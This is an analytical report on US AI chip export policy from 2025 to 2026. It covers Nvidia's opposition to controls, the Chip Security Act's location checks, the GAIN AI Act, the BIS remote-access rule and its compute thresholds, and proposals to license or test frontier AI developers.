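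In 2026, Beijing kept chips out even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. This was awkward for Nvidia's argument, because it suggests that Beijing would accept slower progress in AI to support its own chipmakers. An offer of H200s did not persuade it to stay dependent on American chips. Nvidia could reply that the offer came too late, after years of controls had given Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips. James also writes that Chinese-made chips have taken over the market.

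Anthropic's fear didn't fully come true either, because most of the chips never reached the buyers' mainland data centers. Still, 10,000 H200s running at peak speed would perform 10^26 operations in about four months, enough to reach the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

### What a location check reports

The United States also has to deal with chips that reach China through other countries, whatever it decides to sell there openly. According to Fortune, Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and, like David Sacks, cited the weight of the systems as a reason to doubt it. By March 2026, Senator Cotton's office had cited the arrest of people at the server maker Super Micro over alleged sales to China. Weight is also not much of an obstacle, because a smuggler can ship a server as ordinary freight under false papers.

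The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would make exporters verify where controlled chips end up. One way is for the chip to exchange messages with a server whose position is known. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

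maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose an exporter ships chips to Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers from a server in Singapore. A reply within 4 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 400 kilometers of the server. If a smuggler has moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, its reply will take at least 26 milliseconds.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is where it should be. A slow one may only mean a bad connection. The check gives a rough location without GPS and doesn't have to reveal what the chip is computing.

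The location check would not work in some secure data centers, which have no outside connection, because their chips could not reply. It would also miss remote use, since a chip in Malaysia would pass even if everyone using it over the network were in Beijing. Congress addressed remote access in separate bills.

### Nvidia's objection to built-in controls

The US and Chinese governments both put pressure on Nvidia in the summer of 2025. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned the company over claims that its H20 chip could be tracked and shut down remotely. Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes the regulator attributing these claims to American AI experts. A few days later, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that its chips had any such features and argued that they never should.

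The main example in Nvidia's statement is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government kept a way to read the messages, and researchers then found flaws that let people tamper with the system. Nvidia argued that a switch for disabling chips would likewise give hackers a single point to attack, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

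This is a good argument against remote shutdown, since a stolen key could disable hospitals and air traffic systems as well as smuggled servers. It is weaker against location checks, because an attacker who breaks into a location service learns roughly where some chips are but can't necessarily switch them off. But the early bill left room for stronger measures later. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, also planned a bill that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Nvidia therefore had some reason to treat tracking as a first step toward remote control.

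The bill's supporters responded mainly by arguing that it was feasible. Foster said that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Cotton's office conceded that no tool was foolproof but argued that smugglers' concealment methods called for more modern tools. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), supporters also presented the bill as a way to carry out the AI Action Plan.

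In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that can indicate which country a chip is in. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* explains that the software uses the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Customers choose whether to install it, which is consistent with the August statement, which approved of optional software under the user's control. But smugglers won't install it, so it is of little use against smuggling.

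Other chip companies and trade groups sided with Nvidia. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) and warned that they could damage trust in American chips. CCIA and other trade groups asked Congress to have technical experts evaluate such measures before requiring them. Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do what the bill required, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is only Foster's account, and he said Nvidia never put it in writing. If he is right, the remaining objections are about cost and customers' trust.

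Companies disagreed about mandatory location tracking for AI chips. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which six companies backed the bill. They argued that better verification would increase sales and speed up export approvals because officials could be more confident about where the chips would end up.

### A slower and more flexible bill

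The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026, by 42 votes to 0. The committee's text was easier to comply with than earlier versions. For example, it allowed the Commerce Department to accept on-site audits instead of signals from the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the audits only have to be "periodic", so a data center might know when to expect inspectors and could move smuggled chips out before they arrive.

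The committee's version also has longer deadlines. It gives Commerce a year to require basic checks, up from 180 days in the first version. Commerce would have until two years after enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them if it chose to. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks might not be mandatory until December 2027, or stronger ones until December 2030. Rehman suspects that pressure from the chip industry explains the delay. That is plausible, although the sponsors also said they had used technical advice from the administration.

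In December 2026 the bill was still not law, but Congress was considering including it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which almost always passes. Foster planned a stricter bill for the new year, under which a chip could not connect until someone had verified its license.

### American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act would have required a company seeking a license to sell advanced chips to China or another country of concern to certify that it had already met American demand. If a university in Ohio and Tencent both wanted the same 1,000 chips, for example, Nvidia would have had to serve the university first. Supporters made the same argument about scarce chips that Anthropic had used to defend the Diffusion Rule.

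Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the GAIN AI Act would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote to congressional leaders in September with "serious concerns". CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill would cover even the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls.

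Whether the bill would have freed up many useful chips depends on how much older and newer chips rely on the same materials and production capacity. American cloud companies mostly want Nvidia's newest products, so canceling an order of H20s would not directly help them. But old and new chips can compete for memory, packaging and factory space, so making fewer H20s could eventually allow more of the newer chips to be made. A rule about production capacity would address this more directly than a rule about who can buy a particular chip first.

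The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the defense bill in October 2025, but the House version had nothing comparable. The following month, the press reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic supported the act. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report that it could not immediately verify, said Microsoft had publicly backed the act, while officials in Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff that they supported it. Meta and Google had taken no position.

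Cloud companies had a second reason to support the bill. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) says that supporters favored a clause letting "trusted entities" export chips without a government license. This exemption could have let Microsoft equip its data centers abroad more quickly. It resembles the Diffusion Rule's route for approved operators, but without the caps that Microsoft had opposed. Anthropic has no worldwide cloud business to equip, and its support fits its longstanding wish to limit China's computing power.

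White House officials were skeptical of the GAIN AI Act. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* reports that they thought the Commerce Department already had enough control over exports. Congress left it out of the final defense bill in December 2025. A month later, the H200 policy kept part of the idea by requiring sellers to show that exports to China would not disadvantage American customers. That gave American buyers some protection, but cloud companies did not get the exemption they wanted.

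### Revenue, chip shortages and lobbying

Nvidia and AMD had a lot of revenue to lose in China before the 2025 restrictions. The following figures include Hong Kong, and the annual totals also include products other than AI chips.

| Company and period | Revenue from China | Share of company revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, year to January 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |
| AMD, 2024 | $6.2 billion | 24% |
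| Nvidia, licensed chips only, quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 2% |

Nvidia also earned more than half of its revenue in the year to January 2025 from customers with billing addresses outside the United States. This helps explain why it opposed worldwide caps as well as restrictions on China. Billing addresses are only a rough guide to where chips are used, because a company can pay for them through Singapore and install them elsewhere.

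Nvidia kept growing after it lost most of the Chinese market. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Kress's warning in 2023 was about American industry's long-run position, so one good quarter can't refute it. But with that much revenue, it is hard to argue that Nvidia needed Chinese sales to pay for its research.

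A cloud company that lacks the power and buildings to use more chips at home could benefit more from permission to send them quickly to a data center abroad than from priority over foreign buyers. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it expected to be short of computing capacity until at least the following summer, and Amazon expected to spend about $125 billion that year, much of it on AI data centers. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said around the same time that his main problem was a lack of power and finished buildings, and that he might have chips he could not plug in.

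Federal law requires companies to disclose what they spend on lobbying. For 2024, Nvidia reported about $640,000, Anthropic $720,000 and OpenAI $1.76 million, compared with roughly $24 million for Meta. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent around $3 million, and Nvidia's spending rose to several times its 2024 level. In these reports, companies list the bills they lobbied on, such as GAIN, but they don't have to say which side they took or how much they spent on each bill.

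Lobbying totals are a particularly poor measure of Nvidia's influence. AsiaOne attributes the H200 decision to a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Because Huang can meet President Trump directly, the company doesn't need a large lobbying budget. Revenue figures are a better guide to what a company stands to gain, although Nvidia's financial interest in China doesn't make its security argument wrong.

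In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, at a cost it estimated in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Its willingness to lose that money suggests conviction, which makes it harder to dismiss the company's opposition to chip sales as an attempt to hold back competitors, even if weaker Chinese competitors would also be good for its business.

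## Licenses for remote access to chips in 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent American chips abroad even when they could not import them. For example, Nvidia would have needed a license to ship 1,000 GB200s to Tencent in Shenzhen, and BIS would normally have refused it. It would also have needed a license to ship them to a data center that Tencent owned in Malaysia. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a license and rent them to Tencent over the internet.

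BIS clearly required a license for advanced chips that Tencent would own. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), the bureau issued guidance in June 2026 on companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Suppliers needed a license to send these companies advanced chips anywhere outside the United States. This requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so it still applied after BIS stopped enforcing that rule.

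Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the different treatment of rentals to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through a cloud. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. It took a similar view of software on an American server, which foreigners could use remotely as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. The May 2025 guidance on AI training warned providers about some customers but did not restrict most rentals.

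Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, supplied computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The old rules did not prohibit this. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would have been illegal even under those rules.

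### The Remote Access Security Act

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. He told Congress that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions on shipping chips. The House passed the bill, but it had not become law when BIS issued its own rule.

The Export Control Reform Act gives the Commerce Department power over exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It is debatable whether a login from Shenzhen to a server in Malaysia is any of these. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* noted in August 2026 that Commerce's authority to write a rule on remote access was still in question. The bill, if enacted, would largely settle the matter, and it would be harder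 for a later administration to drop than a regulation.

In 2025, technology companies made statements that are relevant to the bill, though not about it. Microsoft's warning about a gray market in rented chips resembles Lawler's complaint. But Google had objected to export rules that burdened American cloud providers, and a law on remote access would put new duties on those companies. Nvidia's argument that lost sales strengthen Huawei also applies to rentals.

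### The draft that lasted about a week

The Commerce Department began with a broader plan, a tiered licensing structure for exports of advanced AI chips, which it announced in March 2026 and withdrew a little over a week later. Tom's Hardware attributes the withdrawal to pushback from the American AI industry.

That phrase doesn't identify who objected or why, and companies had disagreed too much about tiers and caps in 2025 for readers to guess. Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic could each have disliked the March plan for different reasons.

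By late August the department was considering a narrower rule on remote access through countries such as Thailand and Singapore. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, wrote that officials might share it with trade groups as early as September. The final version narrowed the March idea in the way the objectors might have wanted, leaving most of the world out of any tier and concentrating on one group of customers and five destinations.

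### Who wrote the rule, and when

BIS released the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. His departure may explain the release date, but officials had been preparing the policy since at least August. Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was completing the rule and could use it to answer its critics.

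One of those critics was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had complained that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This matters to companies because their export lawyers know the staff at BIS, who will process the licenses but may have little say over whether the rule changes.

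Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department cited its authority under the 2018 export control law to avoid asking for comments first on a 132-page rule. The Biden administration had done the same with the Diffusion Rule.

President Trump left the same day for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. The timing leaves some doubt about how long the rule will last. BIS had already suspended its Affiliates Rule during trade talks with China, and negotiators could treat the remote access rule the same way.

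### When a supplier needs a license

The new control attaches to the chips and not to the rental contract. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a license is necessary when all of the following are true:

- Someone exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them.
- The chips are for a data center that will give a company direct or indirect access to computing power.
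- That company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- The access amounts to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.
- The supplier knows all this at the time of the transaction.

This structure helps with the legal problem Lawler wanted to solve. Commerce clearly has power over chip shipments, so it can approve a shipment with conditions on who the buyer's future customers can be, without deciding whether renting is an export.

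This part of the rule depends mainly on a data center's customers rather than its location. BIS was targeting data centers outside embargoed countries that serve companies from those countries, although Johnson's article places the covered data centers inside them. A site in Japan or Norway, or one that Microsoft or Amazon runs abroad, falls under the control if it serves such companies.

"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the May 2025 guidance. BIS also expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns them directly and indirectly. A Singapore company with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. The 2024 customer identification proposal would have covered American providers but not their foreign subsidiaries, whereas the new duties fall mostly on data centers abroad.

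The 2026 rule goes beyond that guidance because it covers more than training and doesn't require a link to weapons or military intelligence. BIS said it wanted to keep these companies from using large amounts of computing power to train or run advanced models, so the rule now covers a Chinese company that rents chips to run a finished chatbot.

BIS will review applications case by case, which for the most powerful chips is more lenient than its policy on exports. It normally refuses licenses to ship GB200s to China, but it has not said it will normally refuse a license to a Malaysian data center that wants to rent GB200s to a Chinese company.

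### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

With the H100's TPP of 15,832, the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

chips. At 757 H100s a data center is still just below it. The H200 has the same TPP, so the number is the same.

Nvidia sells its newer Blackwell chips mostly in racks of 72. With a TPP of about 40,000 for each GB200, one rack has

72 × 40,000 = 2,880,000

and the threshold equals

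12,000,000 ÷ 2,880,000 ≈ 4.2

racks. Four full racks stay under it and a fifth goes over. Some later Blackwell chips are faster with short number formats and would reach it sooner.

A small installation of 300 GB200s reaches the threshold. With cooling, it would draw about 720 kilowatts, less than a tenth of the 10 megawatts at which BIS told sellers in 2025 to look more closely at a data center. The threshold is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single middle-tier buyer import each year without a license.

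A cluster of 758 H100s is far too small to train a frontier model. At peak speed, it would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. BIS evidently wanted to cover more than the largest training runs. A cluster of this size can adapt an existing model or run one for many users, and a low limit also makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from small rentals.

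TPP measures speed, so it is an imperfect limit on use. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a year and stay under the threshold, but renting 10,000 H100s for a single day would exceed it, even though the year-long rental would provide about 25 times as much computing. A limit on total operations would treat the two rentals more fairly, but a supplier would then have to predict how long each customer will stay, and BIS would have to check usage records instead of counting chips.

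### Linked data centers

An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between linked data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up access across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a company gives Tencent access to 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in a linked data center in Bangkok, neither site reaches the threshold alone, but their combined TPP of about 12.7 million does.

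Nearly every large cloud provider links its data centers so that customers keep their service when one building loses power. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This would make the count easier, but it would also make the cloud less efficient and therefore more expensive, because idle chips in one group could no longer serve customers in the other. The firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects for industry comments.

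A determined customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and unrelated sites rarely have fast enough connections. Running a finished model is much easier to divide, because each site can hold its own copy and answer a share of the questions. BIS covered both uses, but the rule is therefore likely to be more effective against training.

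### Chips that change customers

The control also applies after the chips have arrived. Suppose a Thai operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve only local banks. A year later the banks want fewer chips, and the operator offers a Chinese AI developer remote access to 1,000 of them. The operator now needs a license, even though the chips stay in the same racks. It would also need one if it had bought the chips secondhand and never dealt with the original exporter.

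A cloud provider can't avoid export controls by pointing to the foreign parts in its servers. The regulations normally don't cover a foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled American content. Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption doesn't apply when someone in the supply chain knows of a forbidden use, so an Nvidia chip then remains controlled inside a server from any country.

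BIS depends heavily on data center operators' cooperation to oversee remote access. It can check a shipment before it leaves, but it has no routine way to learn that a data center in Bangkok has a new customer. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would not help, because the chips would not have moved. American officials would need tips, inspections or the operator's own records.

### Ninety days for existing services

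Data centers that already provided more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, 2026, to obtain a license. Operators that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

The wording suggests that BIS intends to enforce the deadline by threatening to block future chip purchases. An operator in Kuala Lumpur with a full data center can ignore a letter from BIS for some time, but this is harder if it plans to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips, which BIS can stop at the factory. The threat is weakest against an operator that has all the chips it needs and only wants to rent them out until they are obsolete.

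Operators must have received a license by the deadline, not just applied for one, so BIS will need to work quickly. Microsoft received its first UAE licenses under Trump about four months after the Gulf agreements of May 2025. G42 and Humain waited about six months, even with the support of three governments, which a small operator in Thailand would not have.

Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of past data center deals with Chinese customers significant but contestable. Wiley Rein reads the export controls as not barring remote access by such customers before November 2026. Operators that relied on the 2009 opinion have a strong interest in defending that reading, since they could otherwise face penalties for contracts they thought were lawful.

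### Shopping recommendations and chatbots

The data center control does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shopper or videos for a social media user. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which have large recommendation businesses and also develop advanced AI models.

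Recommendation systems and language models are hard to regulate separately because they can run on the same chips. ByteDance, for example, could rent 5,000 H100s in Indonesia to rank videos, then switch them over a weekend to training a language model. A provider can usually tell when a customer is training a model, but recommendation systems also need training, and telling the two kinds of model apart may require access to the customer's code. Many customers will refuse that access, and a provider that wants their business may not insist.

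There is still a decent case for the exemption. Without it, BIS would spend much of its time on licenses for online shops, and American chip companies would lose sales with little benefit to security. Requiring companies to keep usage records would make a switch in use easier to detect, but it would reduce privacy somewhat.

### Data centers inside the United States

The rule probably doesn't cover data centers in the United States. A license is needed only for an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, and moving a chip from a warehouse in California to a data center in Virginia is none of these. BIS's explanation of the control causes some confusion by referring to data centers "wherever located", but the same document describes the targets as "overseas" and "foreign" data centers, and the BIS press release refers to "third countries".

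On this reading, an American provider would still not need a license under the new rule to rent a Chinese company 1,000 H100s located in Virginia. It would have to consider the May 2025 guidance and any restrictions on the customer. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to verify the customer's identity in this situation, but it never took effect.

There are reasons to leave out American sites. A court can order a provider in Virginia to hand over records, and the government can cut off a customer there much faster than in Johor. The administration also wants more data centers at home. But if the concern is Chinese models being trained on American chips, the location of the chips matters little. A law on remote access itself, like the one Lawler proposed, could close this gap because it would not depend on a chip crossing a border.

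### Five countries with a higher risk of diversion

Another part of the rule depends on the chips' destination, regardless of who will use them. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. This requirement covers a few H100s sent to a Malaysian hospital group for its own scans, but not the same chips sent to a German one, even if neither group has a Chinese customer.

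The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licensing requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

Companies based in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, don't need a license to receive chips in these five countries if certain reports are made. Stan says the American companies must report monthly, while Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. Under either reading, Microsoft must report when it ships chips to its own data center, but if a server maker delivers them, Morrison Foerster's reading requires the server maker to report.

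The exclusion applies only to the license for these five destinations. An American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a license if it will knowingly give a Chinese customer more than the threshold amount. The exclusion also doesn't cover the UAE or Saudi Arabia, where the older license requirements remain. As a result, Microsoft can equip a data center in Kuala Lumpur with less paperwork than one in Abu Dhabi, although BIS has just named Malaysia as a diversion risk.

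| Example, with 1,000 H100s | License under the 2026 rule? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian cloud company buys them for local customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| Microsoft installs them in Malaysia for local customers | No, with the required reports |
| Microsoft installs them in Malaysia, knowing that Alibaba will train a chatbot on them | Yes, because of the customer |
| A Japanese cloud company buys them, and the supplier knows that Alibaba will train a chatbot on them | Yes, because of the customer |
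| A Japanese cloud company buys them for Alibaba's shopping recommendations | No |
| An American cloud company rents them to Alibaba in Virginia | Probably not |

### American cloud companies and their local competitors

The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over other providers in the five countries. If a Thai bank wants AI computing power, Amazon can install the chips while a Thai provider, or a European one such as OVHcloud, is still waiting for a license. The Diffusion Rule was more favorable to allies because companies from 18 partner countries could apply for the same worldwide approval as American companies.

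The terms for American providers are also much lighter than under the Diffusion Rule. All five countries would have been in its middle tier, where a hyperscaler could have exceeded the caps only by meeting strict security conditions and the 7% limit for each country. In 2026 a hyperscaler must have an American headquarters and file a series of reports, but there is no limit on the number of chips.

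The cloud companies largely got the end to caps they had asked for. However, Microsoft's February 2025 position also called for keeping certified, secure data centers. The exclusion treats a company's nationality as a substitute for that certification. This is a weakness if the worry is theft of chips or model weights, because American ownership doesn't guarantee that a data center in Johor is well guarded. It makes more sense if the worry is dishonest buyers, since American companies have more to lose by lying to BIS.

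The five-country list is closer to OpenAI's March 2025 proposal, which had an uncapped middle tier for countries prone to diversion, than to anything Microsoft wanted. The exclusion also exempts Amazon and Microsoft from needing a license in those five countries, which is part of what the "trusted entities" clause in the failed GAIN AI Act offered.

Smaller American cloud companies such as CoreWeave also benefit, possibly more than they would have under the Diffusion Rule's expensive approval process. But they will have to trace who owns their customers and count linked sites together, and they have fewer lawyers than Microsoft to do this work. Local operators in Malaysia or Thailand could adapt by leasing buildings and supplying electricity to American companies. They would not need to buy any chips themselves, as long as the American company is the real recipient and user of the chips.

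Foreign governments may object to the rule. A Brazilian official would have better reason to complain of second-tier status than Microsoft's Polish customers had in 2025, because the rule favors American companies over Brazilian ones in Brazil. Far fewer countries have reason to object than under the Diffusion Rule, but that number may not stay at five.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The same document formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It removed the worldwide license requirement, the license exceptions that BIS had created to soften that requirement, and the export control on model weights. Anthropic had supported the control on model weights and OpenAI had been lukewarm about it, so its removal was a defeat for Anthropic, though the issue attracted little attention.

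BIS kept two parts: a license exception for companies that need advanced chips for manufacturing, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States control chips made abroad with American technology. Without some version of that power, the remote access rule would have little effect, because TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan.

BIS also tightened the rules for chip factories and packaging companies. These companies must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data center chip unless they can show otherwise, and they now have fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer is in a country subject to license requirements. The change is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering their own AI chips through design firms in places such as Singapore. It affects TSMC more than any American cloud provider.

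### What chipmakers and cloud providers stand to lose

How much Nvidia and AMD would lose depends on what customers do instead. A Thai customer who gives up on a local provider may rent from an American one in the same city, which also needs chips. Nvidia would then lose little, unless the new provider is Google or Amazon and uses chips of its own design. But if BIS refuses licenses to providers serving Chinese customers, those customers may reduce their use, move to data centers in the United States or switch to Huawei.

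Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, which gives a rough sense of the money involved. The total equals about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026, though the deals were not all made in one quarter. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after Commerce requested records of its sales. The rule therefore did not cause Nvidia to lose this customer.

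Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle could lose Chinese clients at their foreign data centers, but they gain an advantage over local competitors for other customers. The net effect will vary by company. A provider with many Chinese customers in Singapore has reason to ask for a higher threshold or a later deadline, while one that mainly serves local banks and governments may be content with the rule as it is. Nvidia would gain more from a shorter list of countries, because it sells to the local operators that now need licenses.

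Companies and trade groups have until January 19, 2027, to file comments. BIS can revise an interim final rule after reading them, but the rule stays in force in the meantime. Operators with Chinese customers therefore have to apply for licenses now, before they know whether BIS will change the threshold or how it counts linked sites.

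## Licensing and testing of AI developers

An American company that trains a frontier model on its own servers in the United States needs no license under the 2026 remote access rule, and would not have needed one under the Diffusion Rule or the customer identification proposal. To control such a company, the government has to regulate the developer directly. Some AI companies asked for such regulation in 2023, argued for lighter rules in 2025 and wanted binding ones again in 2026.

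### Who has to act first

Under a licensing system, a developer planning a training run of 10^26 operations has to apply and wait for approval, so the run doesn't start if the agency does nothing. Under a reporting duty, the developer can begin at once, provided it tells the government what it is doing. Officials need some other legal power to stop the run.

Testing before release usually happens when the model is nearly finished. Evaluators check, for example, whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. A test only produces information, so the law also has to specify what happens to a model that fails.

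One option is to give the government the power to block a model's release. The developer can go ahead unless officials object, so an overworked agency lets models through instead of delaying them as it would under a licensing system. A power to block training works the same way at an earlier stage.

A check at release comes too late for some dangers. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. But before training, nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do, so a licensing agency would have to rely at that stage on rough signs such as the planned amount of compute and the developer's safety record.

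### The 2024 reporting proposal

In September 2024, BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports from the companies behind the largest AI projects. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government survey industries important to national defense. Commerce had already used the act early that year to demand information from leading developers, and the new rule would have made such reporting routine.

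A company had to report if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. It also had to report a large computing cluster, meaning one with fast internal connections and a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that comes to

10^20 ÷ 990 trillion ≈ 101,000

chips. The duty to report a cluster applied whether or not its owner trained models, so a cloud provider renting 101,000 H100s to OpenAI would have had to report them.

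BIS would then have sent the company questions about the training, the protection of the model weights and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to reach either threshold, and it could not have refused any of them permission to train.

BIS had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reports, and no final version is known. A later administration could try a similar survey if Congress keeps the necessary powers in the Defense Production Act. Meanwhile, the government has relied on voluntary testing. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the AI Safety Institute, a federal body, test their models before release. The Trump administration renamed the institute and continued the testing.

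### Altman's answers in 2023 and 2025

At the Senate hearing of May 8, 2025, which also covered export controls, Ted Cruz asked Sam Altman how much following the European Union toward a heavy-handed system of prior approval would hurt America in the AI race. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He favored a single federal framework with a "light touch". He did not think self-regulation was enough, but he worried that rules could easily go too far.

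Altman reversed his position on prior approval, since the licenses he had proposed two years earlier were a form of it. Cruz's wording made the reversal easier because it included only an unattractive version of the idea. Cruz also described European law loosely. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess their risks, but it doesn't require approval before release. Altman could therefore say that he was rejecting a clumsy system and not all licensing. But he didn't use the question to defend the licensing agency he had proposed.

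OpenAI had already moved in this direction in its March 2025 submission by proposing voluntary cooperation with the federal government and relief from state AI laws.

### Microsoft, Google and Meta

Microsoft's February 2025 post did not discuss the model licenses the company had proposed in 2023, but the post was about exports. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, as saying in late 2026 that "there is no path forward without regulation". His statement doesn't commit Microsoft to licenses or any other particular rule, so the evidence supports only a change of emphasis.

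In 2023 Google told the Commerce Department that existing regulators should oversee AI in their own fields, with technical help from NIST, and that it preferred this to a "Department of AI". It had not proposed licensing, so its March 2025 proposal that each government test its own companies' best models was, if anything, a small step toward regulation.

Meta's main concern in 2025 was to prevent controls on open models. It later accepted audits of its frontier AI, but only under a voluntary agreement.

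### Anthropic's move to transparency and back

In July 2023 Dario Amodei asked the Senate to require testing and auditing of new models. By 2025 Anthropic was supporting transparency laws instead, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

Amodei explained why in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so an early law might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. This argument is reasonable, but it fits poorly with his 2023 testimony, in which he asked for testing during the period when he now says transparency was the right approach. Anthropic narrowed what it asked for but did not come to oppose testing.

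The June proposal went well beyond transparency. A qualified outside evaluator would test every model above a certain amount of training compute for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI systems
- automated research that could make the other three worse

The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, with safeguards against political favoritism. Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats airplanes. Private organizations could do the testing if the government authorized and inspected them. Developers would have to protect their model weights and promptly report safety incidents. But they would not need permission to start training, so the plan was less restrictive at that stage than the licensing Altman had described in 2023.

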